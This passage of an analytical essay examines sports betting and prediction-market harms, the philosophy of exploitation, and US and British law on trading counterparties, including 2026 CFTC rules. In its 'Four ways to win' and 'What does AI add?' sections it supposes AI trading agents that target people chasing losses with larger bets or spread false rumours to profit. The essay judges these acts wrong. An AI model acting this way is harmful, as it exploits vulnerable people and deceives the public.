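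### Did legalisation just replace illegal betting?

Americans bet on sports long before 2018, through illegal bookmakers and foreign websites. If legalisation had only moved these bettors to licensed apps, recorded betting would have risen without an increase in total betting. Bank records can't rule this out, because they may miss cash paid to a local bookmaker.

The evidence on debts and food is more useful here, since people who changed only where they bet would have little reason to fall further behind on their loans. They might be better off, with fairer odds and no threat of violence from debt collectors. Arnesen and Matsuzawa also cite a consumer survey in which illegal bettors said they would bet significantly more if betting were legal. Some substitution probably did happen. The same paper cites research in West Virginia that found the money wagered on video lottery machines fell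 by $900 million after sports betting became legal.

Most bettors bet little, and the studies are consistent with this. A small average effect can come from a few people being badly hurt while most are fine, but both credit studies lack the betting records that would identify those few. Average deposits per bettor have been roughly flat since 2022, according to Liberty Street Economics, so betting has grown mainly because more people take part. If the share of bettors who develop serious problems stays the same, the number who do will grow too.

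### Prediction markets and options

Much of this research probably applies to prediction markets, where sports contracts are close substitutes for sportsbook bets. Overoptimism seems especially likely to occur there too. Sports bettors in the experiment by Brown and colleagues overestimated their average returns, whereas research cited in the paper shows that lottery players do not. This is probably because sports fans can believe they know more than the bookmaker, while nobody can be good at picking lottery numbers. Someone trading on an election or buying a call option can make the same mistake as the sports fan. A policy brief on the experiment (Stanford IFDM, 2026) applies its findings to Kalshi, Polymarket and Robinhood, but the participants' linked accounts were with sportsbooks.

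Prediction markets may not cause the same amount of harm as other gambling. The typical Polymarket account in Pew's sample lost less than $2 in six weeks, too little to put anyone into debt. The 9% who lost more than $1,000 are the obvious concern, but the data do not show whether they could afford their losses.

*79% of prediction-market users have lost money* (Hanford-Ostmann and Firfer, 2026), a survey published in September 2026, reported that more than half of traders had used credit cards, loans or other borrowed funds to bet. That figure would include people who deposit by credit card and pay the bill in full a few weeks later, so it doesn't show whether many traders have lasting debt, which would be alarming. Similarly, a person who "has lost money" might have lost it overall or only on some trades. The survey is a good reason to collect much stronger evidence, such as account records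 linked to credit reports.

Researchers will find it hard to repeat the state-by-state studies for prediction markets. Kalshi has a federal licence and has offered sports contracts even in states that never legalised sportsbooks, so there was no gradual rollout across states to study. Its growth also weakens future studies of sportsbooks, because people in the comparison states can now bet on sports too. Helpline data could help if counsellors recorded which product each caller used, but the totals above do not separate prediction markets from other gambling.

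For options, the best evidence of serious harm is the Indian data in the previous section, which show that traders with low declared incomes lost an average of at least a sixth of a year's income. Those data don't measure gambling disorder, bankruptcy or family violence. Some evidence suggests that people trade for the same reasons they gamble. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found investors trade less when lottery jackpots are large, which suggests they substitute one for the other.

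### Does it matter who takes the other side?

None of these studies tests whether harm depends on who or what takes the other side of a bet. They compare people with and without access to legal betting, and the other side is normally a sportsbook. The sportsbook also designs the app, chooses the bonuses and sends the notifications, so the studies can't separate the effect of losing money to it from the effects of its app design and marketing.

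A person who loses $300 of rent money is equally short of rent whether a bank, a hobbyist or an AI agent won it. If AI agents replaced human market makers but the contracts, prices and app stayed the same, there would be little reason to expect the amount of resulting debt or violence to change.

AI agents could change both the prices and the contracts on offer. They could compete and narrow the spread, which would reduce losses per dollar bet. They could also make it profitable to offer thousands of new contracts at any hour, which might lead people to bet so much more that they lose more in total. An exchange could test which effect is larger by introducing automated market makers in some markets before others and comparing how much its users deposit and lose across all of them.

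## Is it wrong to profit from another person's mistake?

Losing a bet may do the same harm no matter who wins the money, but the winner can still have done something wrong. The moral case against profiting from mistakes is strong when a trader causes the mistake or seeks out people who have lost control of their betting. It is much weaker when the trader makes the same offer to everyone and some of those who accept have misjudged the odds.

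Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, and adds that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. Philosophers disagree mostly about what makes an advantage unfair.

The argument for constraining trading agents has five steps:

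1. The agent gains because a person makes a mistake.
2. The mistake is predictable.
3. The person would not agree to the trade if they understood it.
4. Taking unfair advantage of such a mistake is wrong.
5. The law or an exchange may therefore restrict it.

### Does the gain come from the mistake?

An agent that sells a 6% chance of winning a dollar for 8 cents gains 2 cents on average, but the buyer's mistake may account for only part of that gain. If a competitive seller needs one cent to cover the cost of tying up money and losses to better-informed traders, even a buyer with perfect judgement would have to pay 7 cents. Only the other cent depends on buyers overestimating the chance.

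Some trading profits don't depend on a mistake. A trader who bets based on injury reports has better information than other people, but gathering it takes work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that professors also profit from knowing more than their students. Knowing more is not unfair in itself, but lying to keep the other person ignorant is.

A seller might also argue that the buyer would lose the same 2 cents to the next seller in the queue. This is often true, but a pickpocket can't defend himself by saying that another pickpocket would have stolen the same wallet. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Heath considers the competitive pressure on firms to copy their rivals' bad conduct, and concludes that a rival's misconduct may give a firm an excuse but never a justification.

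### Can a seller know who is making the mistake?

A trader can know that longshot buyers overpay on average without knowing whether the next one will. Of 1,000 people who pay 8 cents for the contract, perhaps 600 think the chance is 10%, while 400 know it is about 6% and enjoy the gamble. In an anonymous order book, the seller can't turn away the 600 without also turning away the 400.

This affects how much blame the seller deserves. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that a person exploits someone only if they gain unfairly and believe, or have reason to believe, that their gain wrongs the other person. Ferguson added the belief condition because unfair deals may be so common that people often can't tell which side is getting too much.

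The order-book seller knows that some buyers are mistaken but not which ones, so the seller deserves only limited blame. A betting company that can see a customer deposit more money after every loss doesn't have that excuse. A company that keeps these records but chooses not to look at them doesn't have it either, because Ferguson's condition covers negligence as well as knowledge.

### What do people agree to when they bet?

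A trade isn't wrong merely because one side would have refused it had they understood it. A poker player who calls a bet with the losing hand would have folded if they had seen the winner's cards, but the winner doesn't owe them a refund, because players agree in advance to pay for such mistakes. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people also give morally valid consent in many standard examples of exploitation. If valid consent makes a deal permissible, those deals are not wrong.

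Even in poker, players don't consent to every deception. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* describes a hand in which a player called The-G bet everything on almost worthless cards. His opponent, Mountain Mike, called with four twos. The-G then announced that he had four aces, and Mike threw away the winning hand. Bluffing during the betting was part of the game, but players expect deception to stop once someone calls. The-G lied after the call, so Mike had not agreed to that deception, even though the casino's official rules treated the hand as still in progress.

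People can also expect bad treatment without agreeing to it. Heath cites an example from Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* in which a used-car buyer fully expects the dealer to lie about the car's defects. That expectation does not entitle the dealer to lie. Similarly, most people probably know that the companies running betting apps want them to lose, but knowing this doesn't mean they accept every method the companies use.

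Mistakes made within a contest are different from mistakes about what the contest costs. A trader who misjudges an election has lost at forecasting, which is the skill a prediction market tests. A bettor who thinks a four-leg parlay costs 4.5% on average, when it costs 17%, is wrong about the price of playing. Having agreed to take part is a good answer to the trader's complaint but a poor answer to the parlay bettor's. Frequent bettors who wrongly expect to break even are a harder case, because they know they are in a contest but overrate their own ability.

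Many people would also agree to the bet if they understood it perfectly. Enjoyment is reason enough for an adult to spend $5 on a longshot, and in the model by Brown and colleagues, more than two-thirds of sports betting was worth its full cost to the bettor. People would therefore refuse a substantial minority of bets if they understood them, and a seller often can't tell which ones.

### Is an unfair deal better than no deal?

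Much of the modern literature on exploitation concerns deals that are unfair but leave both sides better off. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book on exploitation shaped the debate, drew attention to cases such as a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The seller takes unfair advantage of the hiker's thirst, but the hiker still gains from the deal, because losing $1,000 is better than dying.

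This creates a puzzle. If the seller had the right to stay at home and sell nothing, how can it be worse to sell the water, which leaves both people better off? Philosophers call the underlying idea the non-worseness claim. It holds that making a deal can't be worse than refusing to deal if the following conditions are met:

- The seller has a right not to deal with the buyer at all.
- Both sides benefit.
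- Both sides consent.
- The deal does not harm anyone else.

Most theorists of exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim. Some writers use similar reasoning to defend people who sell generators at very high prices after a natural disaster.

This defence requires both sides to benefit, so it usually fails in betting, however the philosophical dispute is settled. A person who pays 8 cents for the 6% contract gets back 6 cents on average. Unlike the hiker, who needed the water, the buyer had no need of the contract and would still have the 8 cents if every seller had refused.

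The defence holds for buyers whose enjoyment is worth more than the average loss, or who need the trade as a hedge. But a buyer who gets little enjoyment from it, and pays 8 cents only because they think the chance is 10%, would have been better off if the seller had refused to sell.

A buyer who is wrong about the facts may also be wrong about benefiting. This weakens the defence a seller could offer, that this buyer expects to benefit and nobody else should decide what is good for them. People who buy useless baldness cures also expect to benefit. In an interview for Ritholtz's *At The Money* (2025), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, gives such cures as an example of exploiting people's lack of information.

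The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers find harmful exploitation less puzzling because it usually involves fraud or coercion, which are wrong anyway. But someone who simply offers a longshot for sale uses neither, so anyone arguing for constraint has to explain what is unfair about the offer.

### What is a fair price?

One old answer is that the going market price is fair. John Locke argued that a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there faced the same market. But he thought it would be unjust to demand £5,000 for an anchor from the captain of a ship in distress if anchors normally sold for £100. By this standard, 8 cents is a fair price for the longshot if everyone pays it, but it is unfair to charge 12 cents to one customer known to be gullible.

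Wertheimer set a higher standard. In his view, a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market without undue pressure or gaps in information, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's poor decision-making. If well-informed buyers would pay only 7 cents, 8 cents may be unfair even though everyone pays it. The open offer at 8 cents can therefore meet the lower standard but not Wertheimer's, while the personal price of 12 cents meets neither.

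Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters why the person was vulnerable. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, such as someone having wrongly taken away the victim's other options. Most people who overrate small chances have suffered no such injustice, so Steiner's theory would rarely count them as exploited. Robert Goodin argues that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever the cause of their vulnerability.

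One objection to Goodin is that people may take foolish risks if they know others must go easy on them. This is a reasonable worry about some risks, but it applies much less to compulsive gambling, because hardly anyone develops a gambling problem expecting opponents to hold back.

### Do accurate prices justify the losses?

Heath defends competition on the grounds that it benefits people outside it. Runners who train harder to beat one another may all end up exhausted, and the same person may still win, but spectators see a better race. In a market, competition produces prices that show everybody how scarce things are. A prediction market's price can similarly show the public how likely an event is.

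The argument for letting agents sell overpriced longshots is strong. An agent that sells a contract worth 6 cents for 8 adds to the supply and may push the price down to 7, so later buyers lose one cent on average instead of two. The lower price also gives the public a more accurate estimate of the event's probability. If a regulator banned these agents, there would be fewer sellers, and people who overrate small chances would probably pay more for longshots. Competition between market makers also narrows the gap between buying and selling prices, which helps everyone who trades.

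But Heath thinks competition is healthy only if the benefits to outsiders exceed the competitors' losses. Businesses and households can use a good inflation forecast, but it is hard to think of anyone who makes plans using the price of an 18-leg basketball parlay.

Heath also argues that firms should not profit from market failures, even when it is legal. In Hungary in 1994, paprika producers ground up old paint, much of it lead-based, and added it to the spice to improve the colour. Customers could not see the difference, and honest producers came under pressure to do the same. Heath therefore accepts hard bargaining and aggressive pricing but rejects deception.

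Heath's main examples of market failure are gaps in information, market power and costs that firms push onto other people. The same reasoning can apply to behavioural biases, though they are not among those examples. If betting companies compete to find the customers who misjudge the odds most badly, the company that is best at finding those mistakes wins, and nobody outside the contest benefits.

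Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's standard permits too much, because it fails to rule out significant harms even when competition is perfect. For example, a compulsive gambler could lose everything by trading too often in a market with accurate prices and narrow spreads.

Applbaum doubts that a professional role can ordinarily make an otherwise wrong act permissible. On that view, a market maker couldn't justify a practice just by saying that market makers do it. Heath reads Applbaum as allowing that some harmful competitive acts are permissible once their wider benefits are counted. This reasoning supports selling at an open price more than pursuing a particular person.

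### Is it paternalistic to stop it?

An act can be wrong even if the state should not forbid it. Wertheimer called the seriousness of a wrong its "moral weight" and the reasons it gives others to act its "moral force". Opponents of restriction often appeal to John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

The charge of paternalism is much stronger against some rules than others. A ban on longshot contracts takes a choice away from everyone, including people who understand the odds. A rule against offering larger bets to someone who has just lost heavily leaves that person free to place the same bet unprompted. A rule against spreading false rumours is barely paternalistic, because traders want to know the truth.

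*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposes a test called asymmetric paternalism, under which a good rule greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 parlay buyers misjudge what parlays cost, and a regulator is choosing between a screen showing the average loss and a complete ban.

| | Cost screen | Ban |
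|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of the 200 who misjudge the cost | $40 | $40 |
| Cost to each of the other 800 | $0.50 of annoyance | $15 of lost enjoyment |
| Total benefit | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost | $400 | $12,000 |

With these invented numbers, the screen easily passes the test and the ban fails it. But the screen helps only if people respond to it, and bettors who saw a summary of their past results did not become more realistic. If only one in ten of the 200 responded, the benefit would fall to $800, and the screen would still be worth having but would leave most of the harm in place.

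The blog Overcoming Bias objects that Camerer and colleagues pay too little attention to how real governments behave. This matters especially in gambling, because a state that taxes betting earns more when its residents bet more. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* warns that such writers' proposals range from mild to "downright intrusive".

Even supporters of gentle measures disagree about when to go further. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but that very strong evidence of harm might justify mandates and bans. A compulsive gambler may need a stronger measure than a cost screen, which corrects a false belief the gambler may not have.

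### Four ways to win

The arguments about consent, prices and paternalism lead to different conclusions in four cases.

| Case | Does the loser's consent cover it? | Effect on public prices | Case for restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poker professional plays at an open table | Usually | None | Weak |
| A market maker sells without seeing who is buying | Usually, if the costs are clear | More accurate, with narrower spreads | Weak |
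| An agent spots someone chasing losses and offers larger bets | Doubtful | Little or none | Strong |
| An agent plants a false belief and trades on it | No | Less accurate | Very strong |

The poker professional's opponents know that some players are better than others, and they can leave. But an article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a difficult case, an opponent named Tex who arrives with bundles of cash and announces that he will get drunk and play until he or everyone else is broke. He can afford to lose the money, and he plans to return every week. According to the article, there is nothing wrong with playing him while he is sober, but once he is drunk he can no longer consent to continue, so the others should stop.

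Many professionals reply that Tex chose to drink. According to the article, that choice makes him responsible for harm he causes while drunk, but does not entitle others to take advantage of him. Tex remains a hard case because he made the whole plan while sober and could easily afford the losses. If he had come for a quiet game and lost his judgement by accident, the case for stopping would be much clearer.

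Some of the people a market maker trades with may be in no state to trade, but the market maker can't see who they are, so it can't tell when to stop. The exchange often can, because it sees each account's deposits and losses. Any duty to intervene therefore falls more naturally on the exchange.

In the third case, a customer has lost $300 in an evening and raised their stakes from $10 to $80. An agent notices this and offers them a $220 bet at standard odds, on which it will make $10 on average. The price passes Locke's test because everyone else gets the same odds. The agent acts wrongly by targeting this person at this moment. Wertheimer's concern about taking advantage of someone's poor decision-making describes the problem better. Unlike Tex, people who chase losses rarely planned to do so, and some have been trying to quit.

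The agent could be wrong about some people, and perhaps three in ten of those it identifies are wealthy and having a good time. Those three lose almost nothing if it makes no offer, since they can still ask for a $220 bet themselves. The other seven may avoid a serious loss, so a rule against such offers does well on Camerer and colleagues' test.

In the last case, an agent spreads a false report that a candidate is ill. People who believe it sell Yes contracts to the agent for 40 cents when they are worth 55. This is harder to defend than a bluff in poker, because poker players know that any bet may be a bluff, and a bluff misleads only the people at the table. The false report also misleads voters who have never traded, and it moves the price away from what the contracts are worth, so the agent can't claim to be improving the public's information.

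### What does AI add?

These judgements would be the same if a person were doing the trading. AI matters because it can make the worse cases more common and more profitable.

AI's most important contribution is its ability to make predictions about individual people. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025) argue that algorithms tend to help consumers who are well informed and judge their needs well, but can seriously harm those who lack information or have behavioural biases. Better predictions help a seller find what suits a well-informed customer, but they can also reveal how much the seller can overcharge a mistaken one.

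Three people might pay up to 7, 8 and 12 cents for a contract worth 6 cents. If all three buy it at an open price of 7 cents, they lose a total of 3 cents on average. If a seller can predict each person's limit and charge that, their average losses are 1, 2 and 6 cents, or 9 in total. The total loss triples, and the most mistaken person bears two-thirds of it. A seller can't set personal prices in an anonymous order book, but could where customers request individual quotes.

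In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill accepts personalized pricing that charges richer customers more, because poorer people can then afford the product. He considers it potentially exploitative to set prices according to what a customer doesn't know. Sunstein told Ritholtz that exploiting people's biases or ignorance to sell at bad prices is "in the same universe as fraud and deception". That seems right for a seller who singles out the person making the mistake, but it is too harsh for someone who posts an open offer in an order book.

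Such predictions can concern people's emotions as well as price. CEME's review *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein* describes the book's example of a leaked Facebook document, which reportedly showed that the company could identify when young users felt stressed or defeated and use this to target advertising. A betting agent with a similar ability could wait until a customer was least likely to refuse a bet.

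The review also criticises the book for dividing consumers into sophisticated and unsophisticated, since a person can be well informed about one product and not another. Bar-Gill and Sunstein say, however, that the terms describe how likely someone is to make a mistake, not fixed types of people. Their definition fits the evidence that losses on longshot bets on Polymarket come from a wide and changing set of buyers. It also makes predictions about individuals more worrying, because an agent that can recognise a temporary lapse could profit from almost anyone.

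Small advantages add up for AI agents because they can make many trades and work at all hours. An agent that gains one cent from a mistake on each of ten million contracts makes $100,000, though no single buyer has much reason to complain. An agent can also make offers every night a customer is vulnerable, when a salesperson who works weekday evenings would miss most of those nights. A single offer at 3 a.m. is no worse when a program makes it, but the customer may face many more such offers.

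A program also has no scruples of its own. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that taking advantage of a vulnerability is not wrong by definition, but that people think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. A human employee may feel that shame and refuse to send an exploitative offer, or warn a journalist. This protection was never very reliable, since the DraftKings host gave a $500 bonus to a customer who was talking about quitting. Still, a company with 100 hosts has 100 people who might object, and it loses that check if it replaces them with software.

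Customers can use AI to defend themselves, for instance with an agent that refuses to pay 8 cents for a contract with a 6% chance of paying $1. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen expect such tools to reduce the harm but not eliminate it, because sellers have structural advantages over buyers (*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, 2023). A person chasing losses may also switch the agent off.

Blame can be harder to assign when software chooses the victims. Bar-Gill and colleagues note that liability can depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind, a test that is difficult to apply to an opaque algorithm. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics*, discuss whether algorithms could have an unconscious. A simpler approach, based on Ferguson's condition, is to ask what the people running the program ought to have known. If an agent learns that its offers work best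 on people who have just lost heavily, its operator cannot plead ignorance when it could have found this out from the company's own records.

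## What does the law require of whoever takes the other side?

An American broker who recommends an option to a customer must act in that customer's best interest. The trading firm that sells the option through an exchange, without knowing who is buying, owes the customer far less. It must not deceive anyone or manipulate the price, but it may charge more than it thinks the option is worth.

Under most American trading law, people who advise customers or handle their orders generally have duties towards them, while strangers on the other side of a trade mostly do not. Using software doesn't change this, because the duties belong to the company or person who runs it. A company that sells AI trading advice may owe its customers loyalty, but a trading firm that uses the same model to trade against those customers owes them none.

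### Securities law

Investment advisers have the strictest duties. Courts have read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as making them fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Brokers must meet a narrower standard, Regulation Best Interest, when they recommend a trade to a retail customer. People who choose their own trades get less protection. Their broker must look for a good price and decide which kinds of options they may trade, but doesn't have to judge whether a particular trade is sensible.

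In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the fraud conviction of a man who worked for a financial printer. Chiarella had figured out the names of takeover targets from documents that disguised them, bought the companies' shares before the news came out, and made about $30,000. The court ruled that he had no duty to tell the sellers what he knew, because he had no relationship with them.

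In 1997 the court accepted a different theory, under which a trader commits fraud by misusing information entrusted to them. A court today might well convict Chiarella for wronging the printer and its clients, but the sellers would still have had no right to hear what he knew. An algorithm that finds a behavioural bias in public trading records has not misused entrusted information, so neither theory bars it from trading.

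### Derivatives law

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures, swaps and licensed prediction markets. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, prohibits intentional or reckless deception and manipulation. The rule expressly does not require traders to share what they know, unless their silence would make something they said misleading. A separate law bans spoofing, which is placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts.

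Under these rules, a bot may sell a contract worth 6 cents to anyone who will pay 8, but its operator may not first spread a false rumour to push the price up. The law therefore matches the moral argument in these two extreme cases, but it provides much less guidance on a trader who notices that one customer keeps making mistakes.

A swap dealer, a firm that trades swaps with customers as a business, normally has to explain a swap's main risks and its own conflicts of interest to the other party. The CFTC waives this duty when the trade takes place on an exchange and the dealer doesn't know who the other party is.

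Futures brokers must warn customers about risk and learn something about their finances, but they generally don't have to ensure that each trade suits the customer. A business that gives paid advice on event contracts may have to register as a commodity trading advisor, and it must not defraud its clients. The advisor rules could affect companies that sell AI agents to retail traders, but give no rights to the people those agents trade against.

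### Gambling law

A sportsbook is an unusual counterparty because it also runs the customer's account. Most of its duties come from its state licence, which typically requires it to check ages, follow advertising rules and turn away people on a self-exclusion list.

American courts have been reluctant to impose a general duty to protect compulsive gamblers. In *Caesars Riverboat Casino v. Kephart* (2010), a woman who had lost $125,000 in one night argued that the casino knew about her gambling problem and had lured her with free transport, meals and a hotel room. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected her claim, concluding that lawmakers had meant gamblers to protect themselves by joining the state's existing self-exclusion scheme, which puts the burden on the person whose self-control has failed. The Baltimore and Philadelphia lawsuits over betting apps use consumer protection and product liability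 law instead.

### What the CFTC did in 2026

The CFTC spent 2026 writing rules for prediction markets, and several are still only proposals.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Exchanges with affiliated trading firms | Proposed |
| October | Licensed sportsbooks' bets are not swaps | In force on publication |
| October | Event contracts are swaps | Proposed |
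| 23 November | Trade reports and trader identity | Final, applies from 29 January 2027 |
| 3 December | Marketing, incentives and direct clearing | Proposed, open for comment |
| 4 December | Public-interest test for contracts | Final, takes effect 60 days after publication |

These measures mainly concern exchanges, clearinghouses and brokers. None is aimed at what an independent trader owes the person on the other side.

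### When the exchange's own firm is trading

The law currently allows Kalshi Trading to make markets on its affiliate's exchange, subject to broad principles on conflicts of interest and fair access. Some exchanges take extra precautions, but the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that no rule requires these, so the exchanges could drop them at any time.

The CFTC's July proposal, *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), would ban an exchange's affiliate from trading on that exchange for its own account unless it was a genuine market maker. The affiliate would have to quote prices continuously to both buyers and sellers, within limits on the spread. It could not bet on one side of an event, except as a by-product of quoting both. An independent body would check the arrangement and certify it every year.

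The affiliate's orders would also come last at each price. Suppose Kalshi Trading offers Yes at 51 cents at noon, and an independent maker matches that offer a minute later. Exchanges commonly fill the older offer first, but under the proposal the independent maker would get the trade. The buyer pays 51 cents either way. This condition protects rival makers directly, and helps customers only if it encourages more makers to compete. The CFTC acknowledges that it has no effect where the affiliate is the only one quoting.

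The ban on betting on one side could matter more, since makers on Polymarket earn much of their profit by holding contracts until the outcome. But the CFTC decided not to require affiliates to finish each trading period with roughly equal positions on both sides, because a real market maker sometimes ends up holding more of one side. So an affiliate that quoted both sides could probably still sell overpriced longshots and keep the position until the event.

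The proposal is hard to apply to parlays, because Kalshi customers request individual quotes for them and there is no public queue in which the affiliate can go last. The CFTC cites Kalshi's parlays in a footnote and asks whether the condition would work for such requests. This is one of the most important questions the proposal leaves open, because people lose so much on parlays.

Customers would see a notice before their first order in each session and would have to acknowledge it before closing it. It would have to explain in plain language that the exchange has an affiliated market maker, how the two are related and that the affiliate's orders come last. But the notice would not have to give the affiliate's profits or the share of customers who lose, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to trade. People who open the app ten times a day might also soon stop reading the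 notice.

The proposal would also keep the exchange's staff, offices and computer systems separate from its affiliates. This could be the best protection against targeting, because an exchange knows every customer's history and a trading firm with that information could pick out habitual losers. But the draft's binding text only requires exchanges to stop their systems from sharing private information with affiliated brokers, and only the accompanying guidance also mentions affiliated trading firms. Davis Polk reads the requirement as covering both, and the CFTC could easily add trading firms to the final text.

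The final version may be quite different. The CFTC asked 77 questions, including whether to ban affiliated trading firms altogether, and took comments until 5 October.

### Who is trading?

The rule of 23 November sets up a separate system for reporting data on fully collateralised event contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), a reprint of the CFTC's announcement. In these contracts, the two sides put up the whole payout in advance, as in the Kalshi example where one trader paid 32 cents and the other 68. Reporting will follow the system used for futures, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). An earlier draft would have made exchanges ask for each trader's employer and occupation, according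 to Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*.

Such details would help investigators catch insiders. If a speechwriter bets on the words in tomorrow's speech, for example, their employer's name is an obvious clue. The data could also show how much individual customers lose, which Kalshi's anonymous public records can't. But the name on an account doesn't show whether a person or a program is making the trades, so regulators would need more information to measure what AI agents earn.

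### Advertising, bonuses and direct clearing

The CFTC's proposal of 3 December is called "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification" (Newsroom America, *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections*, 2026). It would set marketing rules for exchanges and clearinghouses and standards for their incentive programmes (CoinLab, *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule*, 2026). The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

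*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, lists restrictions on undisclosed influencer promotions, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds displays and credit card deposits. Several of these correspond to practices described earlier, such as Polymarket paying creators to stage winning bets. Limits on credit cards would address a different problem, since customers who lose borrowed money still have to repay it with interest.

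The same proposal covers direct clearing. A clearinghouse holds the money behind a trade and pays the winner. Futures customers have traditionally reached it through a broker, who must warn them about risk and keep their money separate from the firm's. Prediction markets often let customers deal with the clearinghouse directly, which is cheaper and simpler but removes the one company in the chain whose duties are mainly to the customer. The proposal would set new requirements for clearinghouses that admit customers this way and strengthen protections for those customers' property.

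### Which contracts are in the public interest?

Federal law lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 regulation went further and banned contracts in these categories outright, but did not define "gaming". In 2024, the CFTC proposed a broad definition that would have covered sports, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026.

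On 4 December, the CFTC approved a final rule amending the 2011 regulation (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)). Gayed describes a two-step test. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves one of the listed activities, which it does only if an event in that activity determines the payout. If so, the CFTC decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. A contract on a football result would seem to reach the second step if football counts as gaming, but a contract on a sportsbook's quarterly revenue might not.

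The June draft of the rule gives some idea of what would count against a sports contract. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) lists contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, ejections, fights, single plays and games below college level. In most of these, one person could easily fix the result or might have a reason to hurt someone. Those concerns are sensible, but they have little to do with whether customers understand what they are buying. A parlay on the winners of 18 professional games would raise none of these objections, however badly it was priced.

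Timing also limits the test. The draft gave the CFTC 90 days for a review, and if the agency issued no adverse order, the review would end without a ban, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Exchanges could also list a contract before the CFTC had decided whether it was acceptable, according to KPMG's *Prediction Markets*. Many sports contracts would have paid out before the CFTC decided.

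### The states' challenge

Sportsbooks need a licence from each state where they operate. Kalshi and its rivals offer sports contracts without one, because they say only federal law applies to them.

The argument that federal law overrides state gambling law for sports contracts depends on whether those contracts are "swaps". Federal law gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on the exchanges it licenses, and defines swaps to include contracts whose payout depends on an event linked to a possible financial, economic or commercial consequence. A championship affects hotels, broadcasters and sponsors, so a contract on who wins it could qualify. The states reply that this reading would turn every sportsbook bet into a swap, and that Congress would not have abolished state gambling law without saying so.

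Federal judges have accepted both arguments. In April 2025 one in New Jersey sided with Kalshi, and in August one in Maryland sided with the state.

The CFTC's two October rules respond to the states' objection. Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* that one rule removes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and the other proposes to write event contracts into it. According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, the agency aimed to confirm its view that states have no power over prediction markets.

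Under the CFTC's view, two people could bet on the same team at the same odds, and only the one using an exchange would have bought a swap. The CFTC can point to real differences, since an exchange lets customers trade with one another and sell before the game ends. But courts don't have to accept its view, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret laws for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. States are still fighting, and CoinLab reported in December 2026 that California had sued Kalshi.

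If federal law prevails, customers of prediction markets lose several protections that states attach to sports betting:

- **Age limits.** Most states with online sports betting require customers to be 21, while Kalshi has accepted them from 18.
- **Statewide self-exclusion.** Someone who joins a state's list is barred from every sportsbook it licenses. Kalshi has its own scheme, but a person would have to sign up again there and on each rival exchange.
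- **Limits on bets and payments.** Some states ban bets on individual college athletes, and some ban deposits by credit card.
- **Money for treatment.** Many states spend part of their betting taxes on help for people with gambling problems.

The December proposal could replace some of these protections, especially the limits on credit cards, but not the taxes, which the CFTC has no power to levy.

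It is less clear how much the state protections achieve. The studies linking legal betting to missed debt payments and hunger come from states that already licensed their sportsbooks, so a state licence doesn't prevent serious harm. But an imperfect self-exclusion list can help someone who wants to stop, and it works much better if it covers every place they can bet.

### Britain's Consumer Duty

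British financial firms have a broader obligation. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required them to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Examples of bad faith in the FCA's guidance include exploiting customers' behavioural biases to create demand for a product and taking advantage of a vulnerable customer in a way likely to harm them.

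Britain's good-faith requirement comes much closer than American law to covering the wrong described in the previous section. Suppose a broker's software detects that customers place larger trades just after a loss, and sends them offers at that moment. In the United States, the broker could argue that it had recommended nothing and told no lies, but in Britain it would struggle to show that it had acted in good faith.

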